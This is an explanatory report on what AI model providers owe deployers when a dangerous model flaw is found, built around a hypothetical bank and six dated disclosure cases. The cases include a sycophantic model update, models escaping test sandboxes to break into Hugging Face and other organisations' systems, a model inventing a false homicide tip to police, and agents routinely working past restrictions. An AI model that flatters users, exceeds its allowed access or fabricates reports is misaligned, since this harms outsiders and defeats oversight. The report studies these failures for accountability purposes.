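# What AI model providers should owe deployers when a dangerous flaw is discovered

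## What is a dangerous flaw in an AI model, and who has to deal with it?

Most organisations that use artificial intelligence in their products rent or download the model from the company that developed it. That company is the model's *provider*, even if it supplies the model through others, and the organisation that uses the model in its own product or operations is the *deployer*. A language model is a very large set of numerical parameters, adjusted during training, that turns an input (the prompt) into an output. A deployer usually cannot inspect those parameters for faults or repair them, so it depends on the provider to disclose and remove any dangerous defect.

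A hypothetical bank uses a hosted AI model to sort customers' claims about disputed card payments, summarise the evidence and draft letters. It sends the model 200,000 calls a day through a cloud platform (a call is one request and its reply). The provider's testers then discover a flaw that appears in 1 call in 10,000, or about 20 of the bank's calls a day. The provider's staff learn of the flaw first, perhaps weeks before anyone at the bank, but the bank has to answer to the customers whose disputes went wrong. What should the provider have to do for the bank in the meantime?

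Brown (2023) warned in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* that some firms that serve customers directly will lack the power, access or capability to deal with every risk in the AI they use, and that many deployers need information from further up the supply chain to meet their own legal responsibilities.

### Flaws, hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a design for a common reporting form, defines four terms that people often use loosely. A *flaw* is a set of conditions or behaviours that makes it possible to violate a written or unwritten policy on the safety, security or other undesirable effects of an AI system. An *incident* is a real-world event that has already resulted in harm, loss or a breach of policy. *Hazard* and *vulnerability* both mean conditions that may lead to an incident, though safety engineers tend to say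 "hazard" and security specialists "vulnerability". The form also includes a question about whether someone with bad intent could use the flaw, which gives a more practical distinction, that a vulnerability is a flaw an attacker can exploit. "Flaw" is the broadest of the four terms because it requires neither an attacker nor any harm so far.

*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposed defining a flaw more narrowly, as unexpected model behaviour that falls outside the model's defined intent and scope. Under that definition, a weakness the provider had expected might not count. Such a weakness harms the bank's customers just as much when an engineer foresaw it, so the 2026 wording suits a duty to deployers better. However, the 2026 wording leaves open whether the provider's policy or the bank's matters. The bank has detailed rules about dispute deadlines,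 which the provider's policy may not cover at all.

If the provider's duty covered only incidents, the bank would hear nothing in the case above. The testers found the flaw in their own tests and know of nobody who has lost money, so there is no incident to report. When harm does come, it will happen inside the bank's dispute process, where the provider may not see it.

The bank's *exposure window* is the time from when the flaw first enters its deployment until someone contains or corrects it there. *Containment* is a quick measure that reduces harm while the flaw remains, such as a filter, a restriction or a return to an older version. *Correction* removes the flaw itself. *Notice* is the provider's message telling a deployer that a flaw exists and may affect it. If notice arrives two weeks after the provider discovers the flaw, about 280 flawed calls will have gone through in that time,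 in addition to any made before the discovery.

The drawback of a wider duty is that it would cover many more flaws, including mistakes everyone expects these models to make. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a spam filter, whose maker has almost no use for a report of one missed email but would value a report of an easy, repeatable way around the filter. A duty based on flaws therefore needs a threshold, which has to come from the definition of "dangerous".

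### Three ways a model reaches a deployer

In the simplest arrangement, the provider hosts the model and the deployer calls it over the internet. The provider receives every prompt, can replace the model, and bills a named account. But Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, offers zero data retention on request, and a provider that stores no prompts or outputs has none to search when it later learns of a flaw.

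The bank buys through an *intermediary*, a cloud platform or software vendor that supplies the model to deployers. One example is Amazon Bedrock, a service of Amazon Web Services (AWS). AWS keeps a separate deployment account for each provider's models, and the providers cannot access those accounts, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. AWS tells its customers that the provider still controls the pre-trained model, but a corrected version presumably has to go through AWS to reach the bank.

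Who can read the bank's traffic depends on which model the bank chose. AWS's *Data retention* states that, as of November 2026, AWS keeps prompts and outputs for up to 30 days for Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, and may review them. It keeps nothing for Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic does not receive the content from any of these models. For most OpenAI models, AWS keeps only the traffic that an automated classifier has flagged, according to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. These rules can change within months. When Fable 5 reached Bedrock in June 2026, AWS required customers to opt in to sharing their traffic with Anthropic, but by November that setting shared nothing.

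The provider may not know the bank's name either, though AWS has the email address on the account. AWS's *Request access to models* describes a one-time form, required only for Anthropic's models, that asks for a company's name, website, industry and intended uses. The requirement applies at only one of Bedrock's two technical entry points, and a form filed by a parent organisation covers its other accounts. So Anthropic may have a bank's name without knowing that the bank later added a dispute system that runs on Anthropic's model.

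A cloud company that sells access to a model does not always run it, so a deployer has to ask who operates the service. AWS customers can also buy the Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic operates. Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS* explains that customer data is processed outside AWS's boundary. Microsoft sells Claude on similar terms, with Anthropic running the model and acting as data processor. But when Microsoft hosts a model itself, prompts and outputs do not go to OpenAI or the other developers.

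In the third form, the provider publishes the model's *weights* (its parameters), and the deployer runs them on machines it controls. The deployer can alter the model and see all of its own traffic, which the provider cannot see. The provider often does not know who has a copy, and it cannot mitigate vulnerabilities in the model after release, as *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) points out.

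Public warnings are not enough to protect deployers. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, searched public code for 16,977 models that a security database had flagged on Hugging Face, the main public library of models. They found 3,757 of them across more than 5,000 projects. The defects were security problems, such as hidden code that runs when someone loads the file, not bad behaviour in a working model. But the flags were public, and none of the recurring code patterns that Nguyen and colleagues extracted included a check on where the model came from.

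| Form of supply | Who can see the traffic | Who can change the model | Who knows the deployer's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted by the provider | Deployer and provider, within agreed retention limits | Provider | Provider |
| Hosted by an intermediary | Deployer; for some models the intermediary too | Provider makes a new version, intermediary installs it | Intermediary; the provider only sometimes |
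| Weights run by the deployer | Deployer | Deployer, in its own copy; the provider can only publish a new one | Often nobody upstream |

### How a model flaw differs from a software bug

Software companies have dealt with defects for decades, but model flaws need separate treatment, partly because they appear with some probability. A conventional bug usually recurs whenever someone repeats the conditions that trigger it, while a model can answer the same prompt safely many times and then fail.

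Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a given query produces a given behaviour its *elicitation probability*. If *n* queries have elicitation probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ).

Suppose every call at the bank has the same 1-in-10,000 chance of triggering the flaw. A trial of 1,000 calls before launch would miss it about 90% of the time, and the bank would need roughly 30,000 test calls for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. In live use, the flaw would appear about 20 times on the first day.

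The chance of failure is rarely the same for every query. Jones and colleagues found that risk is often concentrated in the few queries most likely to elicit the failure. The bank's 20 daily failures might be spread randomly across customers, or nearly all of them might involve one kind of dispute, where the model fails almost every time. The second pattern is far easier to contain, but it is far worse for customers with that kind of dispute.

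The method uses the worst queries in a small test to forecast failures in a much larger deployment. In forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the misuse risk estimates were within a factor of ten of the true figure. But the method assumes that the test queries resemble the deployment's, which a provider cannot be sure of if it never sees the bank's traffic.

Whether a flaw appears also depends on what surrounds the model. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as trained parameters and architecture, and a system as the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. The deployer often writes the standing instructions, connects the tools and chooses the settings. The paper cites a Chinese case in which the court held the developers of an application called AlienChat responsible for obscene output because their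 components had elicited it from the underlying model. Conversely, a bank's narrow instructions may suppress a flaw that is obvious in other deployments. A provider that knows only the model therefore cannot always state a deployment's *affected status*, meaning whether it is affected, not affected, fixed or still under investigation.

There may be no line of code to patch when a model is flawed. Cattell and colleagues list the remedies as retraining the model, changing its architecture or redefining its purpose. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) added that retraining can be expensive or infeasible, and can make the model worse at its ordinary work. A corrected model is therefore to some degree a different model, and the bank's staff have reason to test everything again. Many deployers guard against unannounced changes by *version pinning*, which means fixing a deployment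 to one dated version. A pinned deployment also keeps the flaw until someone moves it to a corrected version.

This contrast is easy to exaggerate. Sinha and colleagues observe that small code changes often fix software vulnerabilities while many well-known AI vulnerabilities have no known fix, but they also name software and hardware problems that nobody can fully patch, such as the Spectre weakness in modern processors. For those problems, the industry blocks known attacks, makes new ones harder and adds further layers of defence. Sinha and colleagues conclude that AI belongs inside existing security practice. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) reviewed 264 AI vendors and found that only 18% explicitly addressed AI security in their disclosure documents. It leaves open whether AI vulnerabilities need their own disclosure rules. Either way, the bank needs a provider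 that plans for flaws it can contain long before it can correct them.

Flaws can also pass from one model to another. Developers often make new models by *fine-tuning*, which means further training an existing model for a particular task. According to *One Leak Away* (2025), fine-tuned models inherit weaknesses in the safeguards of the model they came from. Such weaknesses could spread widely. In *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025), 161 base models had 98,436 descendants, about 90% of all the models in the analysis. A deployer may therefore have a flaw that came from a provider it has never dealt with. Longpre and colleagues leave reports of such flaws to future versions of their system.

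### What "dangerous" adds

Four invented flaws in the bank's system show how much the word has to cover.

In the first case, a certain string of text pasted into a dispute form bypasses the model's safeguards, and the model approves a refund that the bank's instructions forbid. In the second case, a letter to one customer contains another customer's address and card number because the hosting software mixed up two requests. This second fault is strictly in the system around the model, but the bank sees only the letter, and only the company running the service can fix it.

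The third flaw can occur only in a model that works as an *agent*, taking actions through tools as well as writing text. When the bank's payment tool returns an error, the model sends the same refund again, and sometimes a third time. The fourth flaw appears after a routine update, when the model begins to misjudge the deadline in some disputes and drafts polite, plausible rejections. No single letter looks wrong, and many of the customers who receive one will give up.

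Severity is the harm done by one occurrence, likelihood is how often the flaw appears per call, and scale is the number of calls made during the exposure window. The leaked card number is serious the first time it happens, while the wrong deadlines become serious through repetition and can be found only by counting them across many cases. Cattell and colleagues describe a similar range, from failures that are unacceptable even once to those that matter only across very many outputs.

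Multiplying a flaw's likelihood by the number of calls predicts accidents reasonably well. A deployer making 500 calls a day would meet a 1-in-10,000 flaw about once every 20 days, while the bank would meet it 20 times a day. The method works badly for the refund string, because ordinary customers would almost never type it. Its measured rate might be close to zero until somebody posts it online, and after that the rate would depend on how often attackers use it.

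The provider and the deployer also each hold only part of the information needed to judge whether a flaw is dangerous. The provider can better estimate likelihood, and it alone may know how many deployers run the model. Severity depends on how the model is used. A misjudged date is trivial in a tool that suggests recipes but expensive in one that rejects claims. A provider that delays notice until it has established that the flaw is dangerous at a particular bank is waiting for facts that only the bank has.

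## What were customers told in recent cases, and how soon?

Between April 2025 and October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published dated accounts of six failures in a model, in the system that serves it or at a supplier. Three harmed the companies' own customers, and the other three harmed outsiders, including a police department, who had not agreed to take part in any test. Detecting a failure usually took longer than telling the people affected. Failures often went unnoticed for weeks or months, but once staff knew what had happened, in most cases they told those people within two weeks, and once on the same day.

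### Failures that reached customers

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI began rolling back the update on 28 April, as described in its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The first statement on its website came late the next day, after widespread complaints, according to VentureBeat (2025).

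In that statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had fallen short and listed planned changes to its training and safeguards. In its account of 2 May, it added that the model had been validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions, and it linked this kind of behaviour to mental health risks and emotional over-reliance. A deployer deciding whether to switch off a chatbot would have wanted that description in the earlier statement.

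OpenAI fully explained the flattery problem within a week of its onset, the fastest of these cases, and it had two advantages. Users could see the flattery, and they complained. ChatGPT is also OpenAI's own product, so OpenAI could restore the old model without waiting for a deployer to test it. The bank would have neither advantage, because its customers would not recognise a wrong deadline as a model's mistake and its staff would want to test any replacement.

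In August and September 2025, faults in Anthropic's serving system made some of Claude's answers worse. According to The Decoder, some requests went to the wrong servers, some outputs contained odd characters or broken code, and the system picked poorer responses more often than it should have. The first bug began on 5 August. In its worst hour, on 31 August, the routing error affected 16% of requests to the Claude Sonnet 4 model, according to Briefly's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude Performance Issues*.

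Some users complained in early August. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains that the company could not easily tell these complaints from the normal variation in user feedback, and opened an investigation only in late August, when complaints became more frequent and persistent. Anthropic admitted that it had taken too long to notice the problems.

The software developer Simon Willison (2025) quoted the notice on Anthropic's status page on 9 September. Anthropic named the affected models, dated one bug from 5 August to 4 September and another from 26 August to 5 September, and said the first affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. A deployer could use the notice to decide which days to check, but not to work out which of its own answers were bad.

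Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) collects two more important messages from the status page. On 12 September Anthropic wrote that it had deployed mitigations for every cause and saw no ongoing issues, and on 17 September it marked the incident resolved. But some customers of cloud platforms were still waiting for the routing fix. According to FAUN.dev, a news site for developers, the fix went out on 4 September but was not complete on Google's Vertex AI until 16 September and on Amazon Bedrock until 18 September.

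The bank buys through a platform of that kind. If it had been using Claude on Bedrock, it would have read on 9 September that the bug had ended five days earlier, and on 17 September that the incident was over, although Bedrock was not fixed until the next day. The status page presumably describes Anthropic's own service, so the messages may have been accurate for customers who bought directly. If the bank had assumed they also applied to Bedrock, it would have recorded its exposure as ending two weeks too early.

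The third case was a data breach at a vendor, not a model failure. An attacker stole a dataset from Mixpanel, an analytics company that OpenAI used to track how developers used its services. OpenAI says Mixpanel learned of the intrusion on 9 November 2025, while SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users' account data* (2025) gives the date as 8 November. Mixpanel told OpenAI that it was investigating, then shared the affected dataset with it on 25 November. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI API Users Hit With Third-Party Security Breach* reported that the data included names, email addresses and approximate locations for the accounts of businesses that call OpenAI's models, but no prompts, passwords or keys.

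Here OpenAI was in the position of a deployer, relying on its supplier, Mixpanel, to tell it whose data had been taken. It waited 16 days for the dataset and published its own notice one day after receiving it. Customers therefore heard 17 days after Mixpanel knew, yet the notice would have counted as prompt under a rule that timed only OpenAI's last step.

The public notice also understated who was affected. OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) first described the people affected as users of its API, the interface for businesses. On 19 December, OpenAI added a limited number of ChatGPT users, such as people who had submitted help tickets. OpenAI says it had notified all of them in its original round of messages, so the error was only in the public notice, where it stood for 23 days. An organisation that relied on the public notice could have wrongly concluded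 that it was unaffected.

### Tests that reached outsiders

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when some of them got out of the closed test environment and broke into the model library Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. The main intrusion ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face caught it and published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, when it did not yet know which model was behind the attack or whether customer data had leaked. The disclosure listed what the company had repaired and advised users to replace their access tokens, the credentials that let software into an account.

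OpenAI staff contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data, according to OpenAI's later technical report. An internal alert on 19 July led them to the connection on 20 July. They told Hugging Face that day and began containment. OpenAI (2026) told the public on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face did, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

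The date of detection is open to argument. Around 26 May, an OpenAI team saw a model using internet access it was not supposed to have. On 27 June, responders traced a security alert to the same kind of test and advised that nobody needed to stop it. On 5 July, they found that models had taken over a piece of software inside OpenAI's research environment, and the next day they warned the software's maker about the weakness. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. If a notice period had started with the discovery of a flaw, as section 1 suggested it should, it might have begun on 5 July, before the break-in at Hugging Face. If it had started with the known incident, it would have begun about two weeks later.

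The details came out in stages. On 21 July OpenAI named one of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, and described the general course of the attack. Three days later, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported growing calls for more information. On 28 July OpenAI added that the models had also used accounts on four other services. Hugging Face had by then produced a 23-page report, which Fortune (2026) contrasted with OpenAI's seven bullet points. The technical report finally gave a count of the damage, including code run on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and the download of four private code repositories.

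Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic started to search the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, in which staff found that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. A setting had left the tests connected to the internet, although everyone involved believed they were sealed off. The earliest incidents dated from April. In the most serious case, the model had reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic stopped all such tests on 23 July, identified the three cases on 24 July, contacted the organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had noticed nothing and might never have known without Anthropic's message.

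In August, staff found test records that the first scan had not covered. These showed that an early version of another Claude model had broken into a fourth organisation in January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reported this on 9 September, by which time Anthropic had notified all the affected parties. A wider scan of about 481 million records found no other cases of similar or worse severity. Anthropic has since built a monitor that blocks such attempts and alerts a person, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

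Businesses also run GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.7, one of the models in Anthropic's tests. The public notices of 21 and 30 July mention no separate message to those businesses. Anthropic said that the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked the behaviour. OpenAI said that no customer data was affected. It later said that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with ChatGPT's software and standing instructions. The bank writes its own instructions and connects its own tools, so that figure does not apply to its deployment.

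Anthropic's next disclosure involved a much milder kind of harm but came much more slowly. On 18 July 2026, during an automated test on randomly chosen web pages, Claude Haiku 4.5 invented a witness statement about an unsolved murder and submitted it to the Philadelphia police. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its records on 28 September. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October. Anthropic told the public on 9 October.

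The police had not known about the tip. They then found it in their records, marked as spam and never forwarded, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable"; the full gap was 81 days.

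The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In another, models submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department in May and August, according to Cross's *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (2026). Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency involved, but it withheld the organisations' names and some details from the public, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These are fair reasons to leave details out of a public notice, but not out of a private notice to someone who has to act on it.

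Anthropic's name for the pattern behind most of these behaviours is "persistence". When a restriction blocked the task, Claude usually looked for a way past it and carried on. Even though it took no part in the tests, the bank would want to know this before connecting a model to its refund tool.

### How the times compare

"Not published" in the table marks a date that the company's account leaves out.

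| Case | Began | Detected | Told those affected | Told the public | Contained | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT update, 2025 (model) | 25 April | By 28 April | 29 April | 29 April; fuller account 2 May | Rollback began 28 April | Not published |
| Claude bugs, 2025 (serving system) | 5 August | Late August | By 9 September | By 9 September; full account 17 September | Rollbacks 2–12 September | Routing fix from 4 September; Vertex AI 16 September, Bedrock 18 September |
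| Mixpanel breach, 2025 (supplier) | Not published | 8 or 9 November, by Mixpanel | 26 November | 26 November; scope corrected 19 December | Not published | Nobody can recall copied data |
| Hugging Face intrusion, 2026 (model and test environment) | 11 July | By Hugging Face, week of 13 July; by OpenAI, 19–20 July | 20 July | Hugging Face 16 July; OpenAI 21 July | From 20 July | Research model shut down 23–29 July |
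| Anthropic's tests, first three organisations, 2026 (mainly test set-up) | April | 24 July | 27 July; one not yet reached on 30 July | 30 July | Tests stopped 23 July | Monitor added later |
| Anthropic's tests, fourth organisation, 2026 (mainly test set-up) | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September | Tests stopped 23 July | Monitor added later |
| False police tip, 2026 (model and test set-up) | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October | Internet access off by 9 October | Training changes announced; completion date not published |

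In the police case, 72 of the 81 days passed before Anthropic noticed the tip. A strict 24-hour notice rule that started at detection would have saved about eight days. In Anthropic's summer cases, an even larger share of the delay came before discovery. Anthropic discovered the earliest incidents about three months after they happened and gave notice three days later. Anthropic held the records of all these tests and could search them at any time. Detecting a problem at the bank would be harder, because Anthropic may never see the bank's traffic.

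Quick notice therefore does little for a deployer if the provider is not looking for faults. The Mixpanel breach is the main exception, since Mixpanel knew about it for 16 days before OpenAI received the data. With the Claude bugs, the last part of the delay came from deploying the finished fix to other companies' platforms.

First notices were also incomplete in four of the six cases. OpenAI later added ChatGPT users to the Mixpanel notice and four more services to its account of the July intrusion. Anthropic added Opus 3 to its list of models affected by the 2025 bugs, and a fourth organisation to its list of those its tests had reached. None of this shows bad faith, and waiting for complete information would have delayed every warning. But a deployer whom the first notice does not cover cannot safely ignore later updates.

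These six cases come from two companies that chose what to publish, so they cannot show how often models fail, how long notice normally takes or which company is more careful. Anthropic found its summer incidents because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look, and a company that never looked would have fewer incidents to report. Outsiders sometimes publish first. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported on 4 August 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 test runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared 80 days later.

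A single case can still show that something is possible. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, so a provider can give a known victim same-day notice even while it is still investigating. The 2025 bugs show that a provider can declare an incident resolved before the fix reaches customers of a cloud platform. But none of the six cases matches the bank's situation, in which a provider finds a dangerous flaw in a model before any known harm and has to warn deployers it may not be able to identify. Providers may send such warnings privately, in which case these public accounts don't show how fast or useful the warnings are.

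Infosecurity Magazine quoted OpenAI as saying that AI developers have no clear standard for reporting misaligned behaviour, including examples that do not look like traditional security incidents, and that it was working on a framework. The US government issued a new demand in October, which Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, traced to Anthropic's disclosures about government systems. According to Cross, AI companies must immediately disclose unauthorised behaviour by their agents and cooperate with law enforcement. The demand would probably not cover a model that misreads the deadlines in a bank's dispute letters.

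## What do model and cloud contracts promise today?

The standard business terms of OpenAI and Anthropic require both companies to tell customers about breaches of personal data. They do not require either company to warn customers that a model has a dangerous flaw, fix it, or help customers work around it.

OpenAI's current Services Agreement took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), an archive that tracks changes in companies' terms. The clauses below come from the previous version, dated May 2025. Most reappear almost word for word in a version for US federal agencies, which the government's purchasing agency approved on 30 April 2026. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* date from 17 June 2025 and were unchanged on 21 October 2026, according to ConductAtlas.

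### Notice of data breaches, but not of flaws

In its data processing addendum, also in force since January 2026, OpenAI (2025) promises to notify a customer "without undue delay" once it becomes aware of a personal data breach, but sets no limit in hours. It defines a breach as a security failure that leads to the loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of the customer's personal data. Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025) has a very similar definition but sets a limit of 48 hours.

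Of the four invented flaws in section 1, only the hosting fault that put another customer's card number in a letter would probably trigger either clause. Neither clause would require notice if engineers found the fault before it exposed anyone's data. The refund string, the repeated refunds and the wrong deadlines expose no personal data, so neither addendum covers them. Anthropic's clause also applies only to a breach of Anthropic's own security, so AWS would presumably be responsible for reporting a leak inside Amazon Bedrock.

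OpenAI asks for much more when it is the customer. Its *Supplier Security Measures* (23 June 2025) require written notice within 48 hours of any actual or suspected security incident involving OpenAI data, personal or not. An interruption in access to the data counts as an incident. A separate clause requires suppliers to promptly report vulnerabilities and new threats that might damage the integrity, secrecy or availability of what they supply. That clause applies even without a breach or harm, so it is close to the duty the bank would want from its model provider.

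| Term | OpenAI to its customers | Anthropic to its customers | Suppliers to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event that triggers notice | Breach of customers' personal data | Breach of customers' personal data | Actual or suspected incident affecting any OpenAI data |
| Time limit | Without undue delay | 48 hours | 48 hours |
| Flaw with no breach so far | No clause | No clause | Prompt notice of vulnerabilities and threats |
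| Correction | No promise to correct defects | Service supplied "as is" | Serious vulnerabilities affecting OpenAI data fixed in 60 days, or an account of the remaining risk |
| Notice of changes | If an update materially reduces functionality | No notice period for changes to a model | In advance, for material changes that could affect OpenAI data |
| Evidence | Audit report once a year, on request | Audit reports on request; customer may also audit, usually once a year | Annual audit, test summaries, and logs on request |

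The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, because a supplier reports to one large customer while OpenAI would have to notify many. "Without undue delay" could also sometimes mean less than 48 hours. But Anthropic also has many customers and accepts the 48-hour limit, so the number of customers alone does not explain why OpenAI leaves it out.

Even the supplier clause would leave gaps at the bank. In information security, *integrity* usually means that nobody has altered data or software without permission. The language of vulnerabilities and threats fits an attacker's refund string well, but it fits poorly when a model misreads deadlines after a routine update, because nobody has attacked or tampered with anything. A clause for AI models would have to list unsafe behaviour as a separate trigger.

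The 48-hour limit also applies only to the first message. OpenAI asks for the details "where possible" and sets no deadline for the rest. A supplier in Mixpanel's position in November 2025 could meet the limit by reporting a suspected intrusion on the first day, then take 16 days to hand over the data that showed whom the breach affected.

Deployers also owe the providers security notices. OpenAI requires customers to promptly report unauthorised access to their accounts, and Anthropic requires the same for compromised accounts and attacks that may disrupt its service. Under the federal version of its terms, OpenAI also expects customers in its government-accredited environment to report notable spikes in severe abuse. Customers get notice of some things less urgent than a dangerous flaw. Both companies promise to tell them about new subcontractors that will handle personal data, and Anthropic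 offers to email them whenever its legal terms change.

Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* also let it designate certain models as "Covered Models". It may retain these models' inputs and outputs and review them for safety, even if it had agreed to keep no data or the customer uses a cloud platform. (As section 1 described, AWS was not passing such content to Anthropic in November 2026.) The terms do not require Anthropic to tell the customer what a review finds. A deployer could fairly ask for that requirement in exchange for letting Anthropic review its data.

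### Changes, suspensions and retirements

OpenAI may update its services periodically, but it must email the customer if an update materially reduces what the service can do. The customer then has five business days to give 30 days' notice that it is leaving.

This would help the bank very little. An update that introduces the deadline error removes no function, and OpenAI cannot report an error it does not know about. A corrected model might also arrive unannounced, because the correction removes no function either, unless the bank has pinned its version. Five business days is also a short time to test a replacement. Leaving may be expensive, because any unpaid minimum commitment falls due at once unless the customer ends the agreement "for cause", and the agreement does not settle whether a worse model counts as cause.

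Anthropic can end the whole agreement on 30 days' notice without giving a reason. It can suspend access sooner if it reasonably believes that the service is at risk or under attack, that the customer is breaking its rules, that the law forbids supply, or that serving the customer would materially raise its costs. It can also suspend access if one of its vendors cuts it off. It promises reasonable efforts to give written notice and to restore access, but accepts no liability for the consequences. OpenAI may suspend a customer to deal with a "Security Emergency", which means dangerous use by the customer or the customer's users, not a flaw in the model.

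Anthropic's terms would thus allow a provider to contain a flaw by switching the model off. This would protect the bank from wrong letters, but the bank would have to handle 200,000 calls a day some other way, at its own expense. A right to suspend protects deployers properly only if it comes with something else, such as an older version to fall back on.

Google has the most formal rules on retirement. It develops its own models and resells other companies' models, including Claude, through its cloud platform, Vertex AI. Google Cloud's deprecation policy, which sets rules for withdrawing a product, covers services in general release but not earlier versions such as previews. According to ConductAtlas, Google Cloud's terms in October 2026 included 12 months' notice of interface changes that would break customers' software.

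Notice can be shorter in practice. On 24 March 2026, Google Cloud (2026) announced the withdrawal of several image-generation endpoints and advised customers to move before 30 June, 98 days later. It may have thought the shorter period acceptable because it named replacements. Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* forbid commercial or production use of previews unless Google agrees in writing. A bank that built its dispute system on a preview could lose the model with little warning.

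Long retirement notice protects customers from suddenly losing a model that works, but a provider may need to withdraw a dangerous version within days. If a contract promised 12 months' notice with no exceptions, the provider would have to either break its promise or leave the flaw in place. A better clause would let the provider withdraw a model quickly for safety reasons and specify what the customer receives in return.

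OpenAI's agreement already has a clause like this for copyright. If OpenAI reasonably believes that someone is likely to bring an infringement claim over its services, it must act before any claim arrives, either by buying the rights the customer needs at its own expense or by replacing or modifying the service. If neither is commercially practicable, it may end the agreement and refund what the customer has paid for unused services. The customer must follow reasonable instructions, including to stop using the service.

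That clause contains almost everything the bank needs. A reasonable belief triggers it, the remedies come in a sensible order, and the customer gets money back if they all fail. A provider could draft the same clause for a dangerous flaw. Fulfilling it would be harder, because a provider can license a photograph in an afternoon but may not know how to remove a behaviour from a model. That probably explains some of the difference, but it doesn't explain why there is no duty to tell the customer.

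### Who pays when the model is wrong

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI, reviewed developers' terms of use in October 2023. It found that the terms gave deployers no assurance about the models' quality, reliability or accuracy.

Current business terms contain only narrow assurances. OpenAI warrants that its services will match their documentation "in all material respects", a standard that a model failing once in 10,000 calls would probably still meet. OpenAI and Anthropic both promise to defend customers against claims that the service infringes intellectual property, and OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November 2026, extend this to the model's outputs. Otherwise the position is much as the institute described it. OpenAI expressly declines to promise that outputs will be accurate or that it will correct defects, and Anthropic disclaims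 any warranty that outputs are accurate, complete or free of error.

Both companies make the customer responsible for checking the outputs. This is reasonable for most uses, because only the bank knows its own rules on deadlines. But the bank would need about 30,000 test calls to have a good chance of seeing this flaw even once (section 1). Making the bank responsible for checking protects its customers much less when only the provider knows where to look.

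If the bank suffers a loss, both contracts limit what it can recover to the fees it paid in the previous 12 months. Google Cloud's terms use the same measure. Suppose the bank pays one cent a call, or $730,000 a year. If the flaw goes unnoticed for 60 days, it spoils about 1,200 disputes, which would cost the bank $360,000 to correct at $300 each.

That is well under the cap, but the bank would first have to show that the provider had broken a promise, and the provider had not promised to warn it or correct the flaw. Both contracts also exclude indirect losses, and lawyers could dispute whether money paid to the bank's own customers counts as one. The cap would matter more if thieves shared the refund string and took several million dollars in a weekend. For trial services, even a small loss could exceed the cap, since Anthropic limits its liability for these to $1,000 or the year's fees,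 whichever is less.

OpenAI's liability limits do not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. A deployer might argue that a provider's failure to disclose a dangerous flaw it knew about falls within that exception, though the argument would be much easier to make if the contract required disclosure. Anthropic's standard terms have no such exception, although they apply only as far as the law permits.

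OpenAI's standard agreement also requires the customer to cover OpenAI against third parties' claims related to the customer's own application. If a cardholder sued OpenAI over a letter that the bank's system had drafted, the bank might have to pay for OpenAI's defence. Anthropic asks for less, mainly protection against claims about the customer's data or the customer's misuse of the service.

OpenAI's November 2026 terms are even blunter about agents. Customers who use its "dots and related agentic features" are responsible for those features' actions and must oversee them. For purchases and payments, customers must monitor their accounts and promptly raise errors with "the relevant financial institution", which in the bank's case is the bank itself.

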